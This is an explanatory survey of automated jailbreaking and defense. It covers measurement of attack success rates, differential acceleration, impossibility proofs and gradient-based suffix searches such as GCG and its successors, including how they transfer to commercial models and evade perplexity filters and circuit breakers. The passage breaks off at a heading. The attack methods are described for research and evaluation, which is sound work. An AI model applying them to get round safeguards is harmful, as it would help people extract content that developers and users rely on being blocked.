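# Automated jailbreaking and automated defense: which side has AI sped up more?

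## Jailbreaks, safeguards and how to tell which side automation has helped

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. People wrote the first ones by hand, often by asking a chatbot to play a character without rules. Since 2022, researchers have automated the search for jailbreaks and much of the work of defending against them. It is still unclear which side has gained more. The answer matters beyond chatbot security because some AI companies intend to hand a large part of AI safety research to AI systems.

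### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous body of writing. At that stage, the model will continue instructions for making nerve gas about as readily as it continues harmless text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, and Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the two usual steps in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on curated conversations, some of which show it declining harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers more like the ones they prefer. Some developers also filter harmful material out of the original training text.

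The result is a tendency learned from examples. The model usually refuses requests that resemble those examples, but it may answer the same request in an odd disguise. Developers therefore add other layers of defense. The most important is the safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts defenses by whether they act on the input, in the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation), in the model's own training, during the generation of an answer, or on the finished output. The training group includes adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it resists them. A model that refused every request would be safe from jailbreaks, but it would also refuse harmless requests. Any of these defenses can cause some over-refusal,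 the blocking or refusing of harmless requests, and most of them need extra computing.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, while a black-box attacker sees only the responses, as any customer would. Xu and colleagues apply the same distinction to defenders. A company can retrain its own model, but a business that rents access to someone else's can only filter the inputs and outputs.

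Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Peng and colleagues, like many writers, classify injection as a form of jailbreaking, but the two require different defenses and their results should not be pooled.

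### How researchers count successes

The standard score is the attack success rate, but that name is used for several different quantities. In an invented example, a tester tries one jailbreak technique ten times on each of five forbidden requests. Chat models generate text partly at random, so the same input can fail once and work the next time. The technique works nine times on the first request, once each on the second, third and fourth, and never on the fifth.

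That makes 12 successes in 50 attempts, or 24%. If the tester counts requests instead, and treats a request as broken only when the technique works on it more often than not, the rate is one in five, or 20%. If a single success in ten tries is enough, the rate is four in five, or 80%. Now suppose each try on the fifth request actually has a 1% chance of working. A tester who tried each request 392 times would have a 98% chance of breaking that one too, and would probably report a 100% success rate for the same attack on the same model.

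*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. The team behind that comparison reported that its own method, which samples many answers under many settings, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known white-box attack. But the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% on a single response. Even if each try had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would succeed at least once about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98). Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, drawn from the 500 candidate strings that its search produces.

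They then tested the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, sending it 160 plain forbidden requests 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In a large study that allowed about as many tries, the best of 17 published jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. (The two studies used slightly different judges, so the gap is approximate.) Llama 2 is old and weak by now, but for any model whose answers vary, some of the apparent success of clever attacks comes from asking repeatedly.

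The judge, meaning the model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded, adds its own errors. It normally compares the answer with the original forbidden request and ignores the disguise. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreaks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge is right on 80% of each system's answers, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but catches 90% and miscounts 30% on the second. Some request lists are also poor. One widely used set of "harmful" requests includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged only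 one of its ten requests about political activity a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

Two honest reports can then seem to disagree. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt-injection success rates were declining over time. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 50% in ten would mean roughly 7% per attempt, which could seem like a decent defense or a hopeless one depending on whether the attacker can retry freely. One remedy, proposed in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), is to run each attack many times and measure its success rate separately, since an attacker with limited time cares how soon one succeeds.

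The choice of attacks also matters. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defense under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimized against that defense. A defense can do very well on static tests and badly against adaptive attacks.

### Where the idea of differential acceleration comes from

The question of which side a technology speeds up predates chatbots. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, argued that bans on commercially attractive technologies don't stop everyone, and that for some technologies a single failure of the ban could be fatal. On this view, people can still affect the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology,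 that would mean developing vaccines and sensors first and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators, using clean energy as their model of a substitute that arrives in time to displace something harmful. They acknowledged that the approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing, and thought both were sometimes possible.

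Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience in late 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's version, "d/acc", stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and puts much less weight on slowing anything down. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responded to the criticism he found most compelling. People in AI safety had argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all the good defenses, and someone must also slow the dangerous side. He partly accepted this, proposing legal liability and, if that was not enough, the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

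Discussion moved to AI-automated safety work in March 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety*. In the first, capable AI systems speed up the building of more capable systems. In the second, people apply AI systems they can already use safely to safety research, risk evaluation and restraint, which lets them safely use the next generation. Carlsmith wants the second loop to outpace the first or hold it back. If large amounts of AI labor go into capabilities research while alignment research is still limited by human labor, he expects disaster, at least where the alignment problem is hard and nobody slows down. Differential acceleration here means speeding up protective work more than the work that creates the danger.

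Carlsmith's list of safety work that AI already does includes screening inputs and outputs to prevent jailbreaks. Jailbreaking is one of the few areas where anyone can check hopes for automated safety work against results. Attackers and defenders have both automated their work and published numbers over several years; Xu and colleagues alone tabulate 34 attack methods from 2023 to 2025. The comparison is imperfect because Carlsmith's race is between safety and capabilities, and a jailbreaker is not building a stronger model. Jailbreaking may also make automation look more effective than it is elsewhere, since an attacker gets an unusually clear success signal (a measurement of whether an attempt worked), while a defender's is less clear.

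### Four yardsticks

Xu and colleagues count papers and conclude that defensive work lags far behind attacks. Their count reflects where researchers put their effort, so it can't settle which side is ahead. Four other measures get closer to an answer.

The most intuitive measure is human labor per result, meaning the hours of skilled work needed for one successful attack or one defense that holds. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way around the protections of every system they tested. Several hours of work is a much bigger obstacle for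 a casual attacker than for a funded group.

Labor hours don't include computation, so the second measure is what each side achieves with the same amount of compute or the same number of queries to the model. The GCG comparison went wrong on this point. A defender's total must include the compute used to screen every harmless conversation as well as the rare harmful one.

The delay between a new attack and a deployed fix also matters. An attack that took a month to find does little lasting damage if a company blocks it in a day. The same attack on a model whose weights anyone can download may work for as long as people keep copies of the model.

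Breadth of generalization is the measure most often missing from headline numbers. It covers how many kinds of request and how many models an attack works on, or how many topics a defense covers and whether it stops attacks its makers never saw. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker reported that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Someone who quoted only the five hours would have left out the much weaker protection on those other harms.

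### Running attacks and inventing them

"Automated jailbreaking" can mean two different things. A program may carry out a technique that people devised, adapting it to each new request, sending the result, scoring the answer and trying again. Or it may devise the technique itself. GCG is mostly the first kind. It produces new strings of characters that no human would write, but people devised the search that finds them. The same is true of most uses of an attacker model, a language model that researchers prompt or train to write attacks on another model. One such method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), runs a loop that people designed, and it often breaks a target in fewer than 20 queries, as Peng and colleagues note.

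Xu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between attacks whose text an algorithm or a model generates and attacks that depend mainly on human-designed rules. In 2026 they concluded that most jailbreaks still rely heavily on human-guided strategies, and that existing techniques "are not yet fully automated".

Defense also divides into execution and invention. A classifier that screens millions of messages automates execution, as does a pipeline that writes new attacks every night and retrains the classifier on them. Creating a new kind of safeguard is invention. Self-play, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time, falls between the two because both can find strategies nobody taught them, but only within a game that researchers set up. The clearest attempt to automate invention is the autoresearch loop, in which an AI agent repeatedly proposes, codes and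 tests new methods against a score. A side could be far ahead in execution but level in invention, and invention matters more for AI-run safety research.

### Two cautions about reading the evidence

A good deal of attack research is defensive work. Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its developer or evaluator to find its weaknesses. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) followed a team that does this for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. It passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The institute also says its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. A tool that halved those six hours would be an advance in attack, but its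 first effect could well be a better-defended model. Whether it helps attackers on balance depends on who has it first and whether anyone acts on what it finds. Bostrom made a similar point in 2002, arguing that developments that advance offense and defense equally are neutral for security unless a responsible party makes them.

Automation's effect is also hard to isolate because it arrived together with more capable models and a lot more money, which also affect the results. An attacker model may improve because someone designed a better attack loop, or only because the model inside the loop got smarter. The UK's 40-fold figure compares different generations of models, so it combines the effects of capability, spending and whatever automated tools the defenders had. Capability cannot explain the gap between five hours and ten minutes, because both times come from the same model. The speaker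 attributed that gap to dedicated investment by companies in a narrow set of dangerous topics, but it is unclear how much of the money went to automation and how much to people.

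## Theory: checking an attack against checking a defense

Before anyone had jailbroken a chatbot, computer scientists had written the contest between attack and defense as a single mathematical problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, were working on image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool with changes too small for a person to notice. They trained their classifiers to solve

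min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image and y is its correct label. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ. L is the loss, which is large when the model gets the label wrong. The attacker's change to the image is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel by at most a small amount. The attacker picks the change in S that hurts the current model most (inside the brackets), and the developer picks the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average (outside the brackets). In practice, a program alternates between attacking a batch of images and adjusting the model on the results, a procedure called adversarial training.

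If the training drives the loss close to zero, almost no change in S fools the model. This conclusion doesn't cover changes outside S, and it depends on the program finding the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, so the search probably wasn't missing much. Even under these favorable conditions, their best model kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on small color photographs against the strongest attacks they tried.

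With a chat model, x becomes a forbidden request, δ becomes any disguise or conversation wrapped around it, and L becomes the harmfulness of the answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers almost never bound S for language models, since any input might draw out something harmful, and that harm has no formal definition to use as L. The developer also needs another term for harmless requests, because otherwise the best solution is a model that refuses everything.

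### One input against all of them

An attacker can prove that an attack works with one transcript in which an input gets a harmful answer. A defender has to show that every input in an unlimited set fails, while harmless requests still get useful answers, and no finite number of transcripts can prove that. Zhang (2026) writes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that attack claims "need only be existential", while people read defensive claims as universal.

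Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge made this argument about software in 2001. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, he supposed that Windows 2000 had a million bugs and noted that different testers find different ones. If a defender finds and fixes 10,000 of them at random, an attacker who finds one bug has a 99% chance that the defender missed it.

The same kind of arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of working on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 10,000 tries, the chance that every try fails is only about 1 in 22,000.

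A defender who runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. (As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure support an upper bound of 3/n.) Many public test sets are too small to support even that claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts.

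At a failure rate of 0.1%, the attacker and the defender need roughly the same effort, about 1,000 tries for the attacker and 3,000 tests for the defender. But that rate does not protect against an attacker who gets 10,000 tries. The defender needs a failure rate below about 1 in 195,000 to hold that attacker to a 5% chance of success. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 584,000 tests without a failure, or 58 for every try the attacker gets. This is a real disadvantage for the defender, but a company can automate that many tests.

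The worse problem is that the bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests were translated requests and role-play, 584,000 clean results are very little evidence that the defense will stop an attack somebody designs later after studying it.

Better statistics help with the first problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will draw out a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. These probabilities can be informative even when they are far below 1%. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, their method assumes that later queries come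 from the same distribution as the test queries, and their simulated attackers did not adapt.

Published results often lack the details needed for any of these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a Gemini report that counted a challenge as solved if any of N attempts worked, with N ranging from 5 to 30. A reported 0% might not mean zero successes if the report gives neither the denominator nor a rounding rule.

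### Why an optimizer has an easier time with attacks

An optimizer, whether a gradient method or an AI agent, needs a score for each candidate it tries. One response is enough to score an attack, or a few dozen if the model's answers vary. A defense's score is the "max" inside the brackets, which is the damage done by the best attack on it. Scoring one defense therefore requires a whole search to find that attack, and then tests on harmless requests.

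Stopping a search too early also affects the two sides differently. An attacker whose search stops too early knows they have no jailbreak yet, but stopping the search early in a defense evaluation makes the defense look better than it is. An optimizer that keeps the highest scorer among thousands of defenses will then tend to select one that happens to block that particular search, whether or not it would stop other attackers. This seems a stronger reason than the sample counts to expect automation to favor attack.

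Searching over text is hard for attackers too, because text comes in discrete pieces and gradients are a much poorer guide than they are for images. Rando and colleagues described the automated searches of the time as close to random, and noted that the best jailbreaks often came from human experts. But a search that is poor at finding attacks is also a poor test of defenses. If people can find attacks that the search can't, the defender's score is wrong in the way described above.

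### When the attacker misjudges success

The argument assumes that attackers can tell when an attack has succeeded, and for a long time many researchers couldn't. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, but they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then hired five people to rate 1,361 model responses for how useful they were for harmful purposes, and compared these ratings with those of automated judges.

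The crudest judge, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, scored responses 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also ranked the jailbreak methods more nearly backwards than forwards, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. An optimizer that trusted it could easily have moved away from the jailbreaks that worked. The judge that Souly and colleagues built instead uses the score

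(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Its average error in either direction was close to zero.

Bad judges can still mislead people. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a translation attack on three small open models. Its success rate was 96.0% by the refusal-phrase method and 2.7% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. They read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

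This weakens the case for a large attack advantage, but perhaps less than it seems. Souly and colleagues found that most of the 37 jailbreaks they tried gave poor answers, yet an attacker who picked the best one for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three models they tested. They also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, which helps explain the poor answers. That protection is fading. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. On average, the jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

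Attackers also need to check only their apparent successes. If a simple automated judge flags 20 answers out of 10,000, a person can read all 20. A defender using the same judge has to worry about successful attacks that it missed among the other 9,980.

Someone who lacks the expertise to tell a correct procedure from a wrong one can't judge whether an attack worked by reading the answer, and some defenses exploit this. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes open models that give falsified answers once an attacker has removed their safety training. Asking such a model to audit its own answers was useless, because it flagged correct and false values alike. However, an attack on a 27-billion-parameter model did reconstruct the correct information. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines a related defense, which misleads an automated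 attacker's judge. This can greatly increase the resources an attack needs, but if the defense sometimes misses an attack and the judge sometimes recognizes a real success, the attacker's chance of success still approaches 1 as the number of tries grows.

### Proofs that no defense is perfect

Several groups have tried to prove that perfect defense is impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two authors, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight 1 − α. Each sentence in the prompt that sounds like the ill-behaved author makes the model more inclined to continue as that author. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, where β measures how different the two authors are, the ill-behaved one takes over after roughly

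log(1/α) / β

sentences. The full theorem adds a little to this length, depending on how closely the attacker wants the model to match the ill-behaved author. Since the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that merely makes bad behavior rarer buys very little. With β at 5, the low end of their estimates, making the ill-behaved author 148 times rarer adds one sentence to the attack. In an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 13B, they estimated the ratio at about three sentences.

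The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the two authors stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that the ill-behaved author behaves badly whatever the prompt. It covers a model with fixed weights and no separate classifier screening the conversation. The experiments used a specially trained model as a stand-in for the ill-behaved author, and tested traits such as agreeableness rather than dangerous outputs such as weapons instructions.

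Screening has its own impossibility results. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior is acceptable. A filter therefore can't recognize every harmful program that a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but their other main proof covers outputs of limited length. If a model can apply any encoding the user describes, any harmless-looking output might encode a harmful one, so a filter that sees only outputs must allow everything or nothing. This proof doesn't apply to a filter that also sees the request, though such a filter may still miss a user who asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them later.

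*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that reads requests can miss a hidden instruction if it runs much faster than the model it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but the faster filter can't tell that there is an instruction at all. The proof relies on a contrived model, and it doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model it protects. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers defenses that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It proves that, under certain conditions, no such defense can change smoothly with its input, preserve the model's usefulness and make every output safe all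 at once. The proof doesn't rule out retraining the model or giving up some usefulness.

These are mostly proofs that an attack exists, which alone doesn't help an attacker find it, just as knowing that an encrypted file has a key doesn't help a thief open it. Wolf and colleagues also give a way to construct the attack, but it requires a good imitation of the ill-behaved author.

### What the defender has and the attacker lacks

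Glukhov and colleagues argued that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where people routinely manage "unsolvable" problems by controlling access and monitoring users. *The worst truism in information security* argues more generally that a defender's job isn't only to eliminate vulnerabilities. Good security teams also restrict what a successful intruder can reach, and detect intruders quickly enough to limit the damage.

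Detection can change the earlier arithmetic a great deal. Take the attack with a 0.1% chance of success per try, and suppose the company notices 1% of the failed tries and bans the account each time. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01),

or about 9%, no matter how many tries the attacker had planned. A monitor that misses 99% of failed attempts has turned a near-certainty into a long shot. The attacker can open more accounts, and would need about 11 on average, so much depends on how hard accounts are to get. The company also has to avoid banning innocent customers, who vastly outnumber attackers. None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because there is no account to ban. An attacker may also practice on such a model first and bring only the finished attack to the company's service.

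The defender also has private information. A company can study its own model's internals, keep the details of its classifiers secret and look for patterns across millions of conversations, while each attacker sees only a few of them. It can also produce as many labeled training examples as it can pay for. When the company disguises a forbidden request, it already knows the result is an attack, so it doesn't need a judge to label it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a classifier trained on such examples recognizes disguises that nobody thought to generate.

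Rando and colleagues accept that layered and partly hidden defenses protect users, but argue that outsiders can't test such defenses properly. Companies update their models without announcement, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's experiment. A defense whose output filter resembles the judge can also score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may well be harder to attack, but they see very little progress against the worst attacks, as opposed to typical ones.

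The research literature probably exaggerates the attackers' lead. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among the works cited by 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, and argued that reviewers hold the two kinds to different standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favorable conditions, while a defense paper has to withstand many attacks on many models without making the models less useful. Companies also have reasons not to publish the defenses they use.

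In theory, if attackers can retry freely and recognize success, an automated search should confirm an attack sooner than an equal search confirms a defense. The size of that advantage depends on quantities that no theorem gives, above all the chance of success per try and how it changes as each side spends more. If each try costs one cent and has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 tries cost $10 and have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the chance per try is one in a billion, the same 63% chance costs $10 million, but the defender still has not proved that every attack fails.

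## Experiments with gradient-based attack search

An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can use its gradients to guide a search for jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and most later searches of this kind build on it. GCG leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string that usually looks like gibberish. Earlier automatic searches had mostly failed against chat models.

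### How the search works

Because harmfulness is hard to score directly, GCG measures how likely the model is to begin its answer with a chosen opening, a phrase that agrees to help and restates the request. Zou and colleagues expected a model that had started this way to carry on and give the harmful content. If the opening consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ to t_H, the score of a suffix s is

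L(s) = −[log p(t₁ | request, s) + log p(t₂ | request, s, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | request, s, t₁, …, t_{H−1})].

The token-forcing loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model produces the whole opening the attacker wants, so a loss of 2.0 means a probability of about 14%. The attacker tries to make the loss as low as possible.

With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to test at every step. One gradient computation estimates the effect of all of them at once. But the estimates are often wrong, because a gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* gives this as the reason GCG must check its candidates by running the model.

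In an invented example, the suffix has three positions and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, so 2,997 swaps are possible. The current loss is 2.0. The program computes the gradient, shortlists the four most promising tokens for each position, and tests six of those 12 swaps, chosen at random. One swap in the first position has a predicted loss of 1.2, but running the model with it gives 2.3. A swap in the third position has a predicted loss of 1.7 and gives 1.5, the lowest of the six. The program makes that swap, which raises the probability of the opening from 14% to 22%, and starts the next round from the new suffix.

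In the 2023 experiments, the program shortlisted 256 tokens for each of 20 positions and tested 512 swaps per round for 500 rounds, a total of 256,000 candidates for one suffix. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, was almost the same, but it chose one position in advance each round and tested swaps only there.

To make a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over many requests, and over several models if the suffix is meant to work on more than one. Zou and colleagues got better results when they introduced the requests one at a time, adding each after the suffix had worked on the earlier ones.

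### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimize one suffix on 25 requests, then tested it on 100 others. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests against Vicuna 7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, and on 84% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. AutoPrompt did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2. Oddly, GCG did worse on Llama 2 when it optimized a separate suffix for each request, reaching 56%.

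The result that drew the most attention was transfer: suffixes optimized on one model also work on another. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes optimized on small open models with 388 requests to commercial systems whose weights they didn't have. In the table, the single suffix was optimized on four open models, and in the last column an attack counts as successful if any of four suffixes worked on the request.

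| Commercial model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 success rates use a lenient measure, which counted an attack as successful if any of eight sampled answers was harmful. The success on GPT models may be partly because Vicuna, one of the source models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The attacks almost always failed on Claude 2. All of these systems are now several generations old.

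Later tests of GCG itself found lower success rates. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues ran it on ten open models, each with a system prompt telling the model to be safe. It succeeded on an average of 28% of requests, with 70% on Vicuna 13B but only 9% on Llama 3 8B. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Tan, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that larger models are harder to attack, but the three models come from different companies, so their training may matter as much as their size. Their search was also much shorter than the one in 2023, with about 20,000 candidates per suffix. GCG's success rate appears to depend a great deal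 on the setup. On Llama 3.2 1B, where Tan and colleagues reached 39.9%, Boreiko and colleagues reached 1% with different requests, a different judge and the safety prompt.

### What the descendants improved

Many researchers have tried to make the same search faster. Probe Sampling uses a small model to screen candidates before testing them on the large one. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, changed several tokens per round, started from a suffix that already worked on an easier request, and made the target opening more explicitly harmful. These changes raised the success rate on 50 requests to nearly 100% on four open models of the time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activity instead of computing it separately.

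How a search divides its budget also affects its success. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, replaced one run of 500 rounds with ten runs of 30 rounds, then continued the four most promising for 50 rounds each. For the same total number of rounds, success on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain came from choosing suffixes by their results on the hardest requests, since an average can look good when only the easy requests are improving.

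A second line of work lets text change gradually. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) represents each suffix position as a blend of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The program takes an ordinary gradient step, adjusts the weights so that they are again non-negative and sum to one, and pushes each blend toward fewer tokens. It then rounds every position to its heaviest token and checks the loss of the resulting text. Earlier blending methods had barely worked on chat models because a good blend often became useless once rounded. The new version matched GCG with as little as a tenth of the compute, at least on Vicuna and two Falcon models, which are easy targets.

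Other researchers dropped the gradient. Random search tries random swaps and keeps those that lower the loss, so it needs only the model's next-token probabilities. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) points out that the 20 highest probabilities were enough, and that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 models provided them. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, this method averaged 89%, against GCG's 28%. But it puts the suffix inside a long human-written template, so the comparison is weak evidence about the search alone. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) used no template in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. With the same number of candidates, their basic random search reached 42% on Llama 2 and GCG reached 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

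Perhaps the most important improvement concerned the score. A model can produce the opening the attacker wanted and then refuse, or continue harmlessly. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a case in which GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60% and still got a harmless answer. Their replacement objective is the expected harmfulness of the answer:

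maximize over s the average, over answers y that the model gives to (request, s), of judge(y).

The program samples a few answers, has a judge model score them, and changes the suffix so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. This doubled GCG's success on Llama 3 8B. Against circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, success rose from 2% to 50%. The original 2% was therefore due much more to a weakness in the attack's objective than to any strength in the defense. Nurlanov and colleagues found something similar with a method that takes less compute. They kept the token-forcing loss but saved a varied set of candidates from the whole search and used a judge to pick among them, which contributed to a rise in success from 42% to 80% on Llama 2.

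### Access, cost and strange text

All the gradient methods need the model's weights, and the gradient-free methods still need token probabilities. If a company returns only text, attackers can use neither directly, so they have to search on an open model and hope the attack also works on the company's model.

Finding one attack string also takes a lot of compute. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports an average of 12 hours per string on an A100, a data-center chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, one string costs $24, which is little for an attacker who can reuse it on many requests. A developer who wanted 100,000 such strings as training examples would pay $2.4 million. Geisler and colleagues likewise argued in 2024 that searches with more than 100,000 model calls take too much compute for adversarial training. More efficient attack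 search may therefore help defenders more than it helps attackers.

Boreiko and colleagues built a filter to catch gibberish, but it offers little protection from an attacker who knows how it works. The filter uses counts of how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a large body of ordinary text, and it blocks inputs with very unusual stretches. It lets through 99.9% of normal text and stops nearly all standard GCG suffixes. But when the researchers changed GCG to consider only swaps that pass the filter, its average success rate fell only from 28% to 24%. Random search's success rate fell from 89% to 82%.

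### Uneven transfer

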